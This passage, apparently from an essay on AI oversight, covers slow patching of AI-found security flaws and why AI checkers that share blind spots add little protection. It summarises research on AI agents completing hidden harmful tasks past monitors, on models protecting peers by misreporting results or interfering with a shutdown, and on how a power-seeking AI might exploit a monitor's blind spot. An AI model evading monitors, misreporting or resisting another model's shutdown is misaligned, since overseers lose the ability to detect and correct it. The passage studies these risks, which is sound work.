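| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The rows are not strict subsets of one another, because 3,225 reports went to maintainers without outside review. Human review is the main bottleneck before a report goes out, and Anthropic says it has confirmed flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report.

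Patrick Garrity at VulnCheck gives a harsher count. He found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, while maintainers had received another 4,866, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the project added nearly 12,000 findings between early September and November but marked only 15 more as fixed.

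KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the two counts of fixed flaws. The count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while 217 covers only entries with the status "fixed". The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. The project has therefore fixed more than 217 flaws, but even on Anthropic's count of 629, maintainers have patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Many of the reports are recent, so this share should rise.

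The difference greatly affects the balance between attack and defence. In the earlier example of a program with 20 flaws, an attacker that found 2 per cent of them had about a 4 per cent chance of getting in, because the defender found 90 per cent and repaired them all. If the defender repairs only one in eight of the flaws it finds, the attacker's chance rises to 30 per cent, close to the 33 per cent it would have with no defender, even though the defender still finds 45 times as many flaws as the attacker.

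Some of the reports are also wrong or unimportant. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he analysed, 19 described no vulnerability and six described flaws of low severity. Someone has to spend time identifying such reports. KIberblick itself runs a much smaller project, which checks each finding before reporting it. By its own figures, the project has reported 120 flaws in 15 programs, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them. Because of this checking, it finds far fewer flaws.

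Microsoft's experience shows that repair can also speed up. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the company released fixes for more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any full year before 2026, and credited language models with finding so many. It fixed another 1,093 in November, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), compared with an average of about 100 a month a year earlier. Microsoft owns its code, pays its engineers and can send updates to its customers, advantages that most volunteers lack. But the companies that use its software often have to test updates before installing them, and the larger batches are straining their security teams. By mid-October, only 26 Microsoft flaws had been added to the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities that year, so teams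 that can't install every update can start with the ones that fix those flaws.

AI could do more of this work by writing, testing and installing fixes. That would narrow the gap between finding flaws and fixing them, but it would also give the defending systems broad permission to change the software everyone relies on. The people who grant this permission need good reason to trust those systems, and the most obvious way to check so many changes is to use more AI.

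### Whether AI checkers miss the same things

The arithmetic of Dung and Mai's layers of protection also applies to AI checkers. Ten checkers that each miss 10 per cent of misconduct cases will together miss one in ten billion if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same cases.

The truth is probably in between, and even modest overlap in what checkers miss removes most of the benefit of adding more. Suppose that no checker recognises 1 per cent of cases, and that each checker independently misses about 9 per cent of the rest. Each still misses about 10 per cent overall. Two checkers together miss 1.8 per cent, three miss about 1.1 per cent, and ten miss about 1 per cent. That is about a hundred million times the rate for ten fully independent checkers that each miss 10 per cent, and adding a thousand more of the same kind would not noticeably lower it. Adding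 a single checker of a different kind, which caught half of the cases the others never recognise, would lower it to about 0.5 per cent.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), tested how similarity affects models that check each other. Simple agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two accurate models will agree on most questions just by being right. The researchers therefore compare the agreement they observe with the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show:

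similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two independent models that each answer 90 per cent of four-option questions correctly would both be right on 81 per cent of them and would sometimes choose the same wrong answer, so they would agree on about 81.3 per cent. If two models with that accuracy instead agree on 90 per cent of the questions, their similarity is about 0.46. A score of 0 means that they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means that they always agree. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

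The researchers then had models judge other models' free-form answers to exam questions without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for those models' actual accuracy. More capable models also made more similar mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found on public leaderboards. The researchers also found that when a weaker model supervised the training of a stronger one, the stronger model improved more if the two knew different things.

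A model judging answers may favour those like its own because they are right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could check the answers. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified because those answers were better. But when a strong model was wrong, it was more likely than a weaker one to prefer its own wrong answer. Such cases were still less common for strong models because they made fewer mistakes. Having the judge reason at length before deciding made it less likely to prefer its own wrong answers.

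These studies concern exam answers, whereas *SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice misconduct. It gave AI agents an ordinary task and a harmful one to carry out in secret, and had other models look for signs of the harmful task. The best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed both tasks without detection 27 per cent of the time. The best monitor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which means it would rate a harmful record as more suspicious than a harmless one 87 per cent of the time.

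The agents in this experiment failed mostly because they struggled with long tasks, a weakness that later models have largely overcome. Monitors have improved too, so these figures are a poor guide to the balance between agents and monitors in late 2026. The agents were also instructed to cause harm, so the experiment measures only ability.

### Whether models report or protect one another

A checker that notices misconduct must also act on it. Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, with seven models from American and Chinese companies. They gave each model a task that, if done properly, would lead to another model's shutdown. The models sometimes protected the other model without being asked, for instance by misreporting results or interfering with the shutdown. They did this more for a model that had cooperated with them in the past,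 but sometimes also for one that had not.

The scenarios were artificial, and a model might protect another for reasons unrelated to wanting power. It may have learned from human writing not to betray colleagues, or it may treat a shutdown as a harm to avoid. A model that protects a harmless colleague might still report one that was stealing money. But the result counts against the assumption that AI monitors will be indifferent to the systems they watch.

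In Vaid's experiments, however, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and honest agents warned others. Claude also helped Anthropic search for break-ins by its own models, though one break-in went unnoticed for seven months.

A guard can therefore fail without seeking power itself. Someone who holds only the some-system premise could still doubt AI guards, because they may share a blind spot with the systems they watch or be too lenient towards them. Both are possible on the evidence, but it is far too thin to show that guards in general would fail.

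### When the attacker can plan and hide

A power-seeking AI would differ from the cases in these experiments because it could choose when and how to act, so a high average success rate would not show that checkers could catch it. In the example with a 1 per cent blind spot, ten checkers catch 99 per cent of cases that arise by chance, but none from an attacker who knows about the blind spot and stays inside it.

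The attacker would first have to find the guarding model's blind spot. Copies of that model would have an advantage, since they could predict its judgments. A model from another developer would have to guess or experiment, and each failed experiment could expose the attacker. Defenders can also change their checks without warning and combine people, ordinary software and several different models, which are less likely to share a weakness. This is a practical reason to use a variety of guards even if the best single model catches the most attacks in tests.

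Security records include attackers who plan and adapt, so in this respect they are better evidence than tests on exam questions. Human attackers respond to new defences within days, as the BeyondTrust case shows, and they still haven't overwhelmed the defenders. But a software flaw doesn't change while people look for it, whereas a hostile AI could change its behaviour if it suspected that someone was looking. Most criminals also don't want to bring down the systems they steal from. The 2026 figures don't show how defenders would cope with an opponent that wanted permanent control and was as capable as their own best models.

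Concealment also makes the miss rate hard to measure, because defenders can count only the cases they catch. Lists of exploited software flaws have the same gap, since a flaw appears on them only after someone has noticed an attack. Developers can plant known cases of misconduct and count how many their checkers find. This measures the miss rate for the planted cases, but gives only a guess for cases that nobody has thought of.

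Finally, someone has to investigate the alarms. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a day, and one of them is a real attempt to gain power. A checker that catches 90 per cent of real attempts and wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000 will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and, on most days, one real one. The people investigating them would be in much the same position as Stenberg with his reports. Suppose a second checker has the same error rates, but its mistakes are independent of the first's. If people investigate only the tasks that both flag, they will get about one false alarm a day, and the pair will still catch 81 per cent of real attempts. If the two checkers always make the same mistakes, adding the second removes none of the false alarms.
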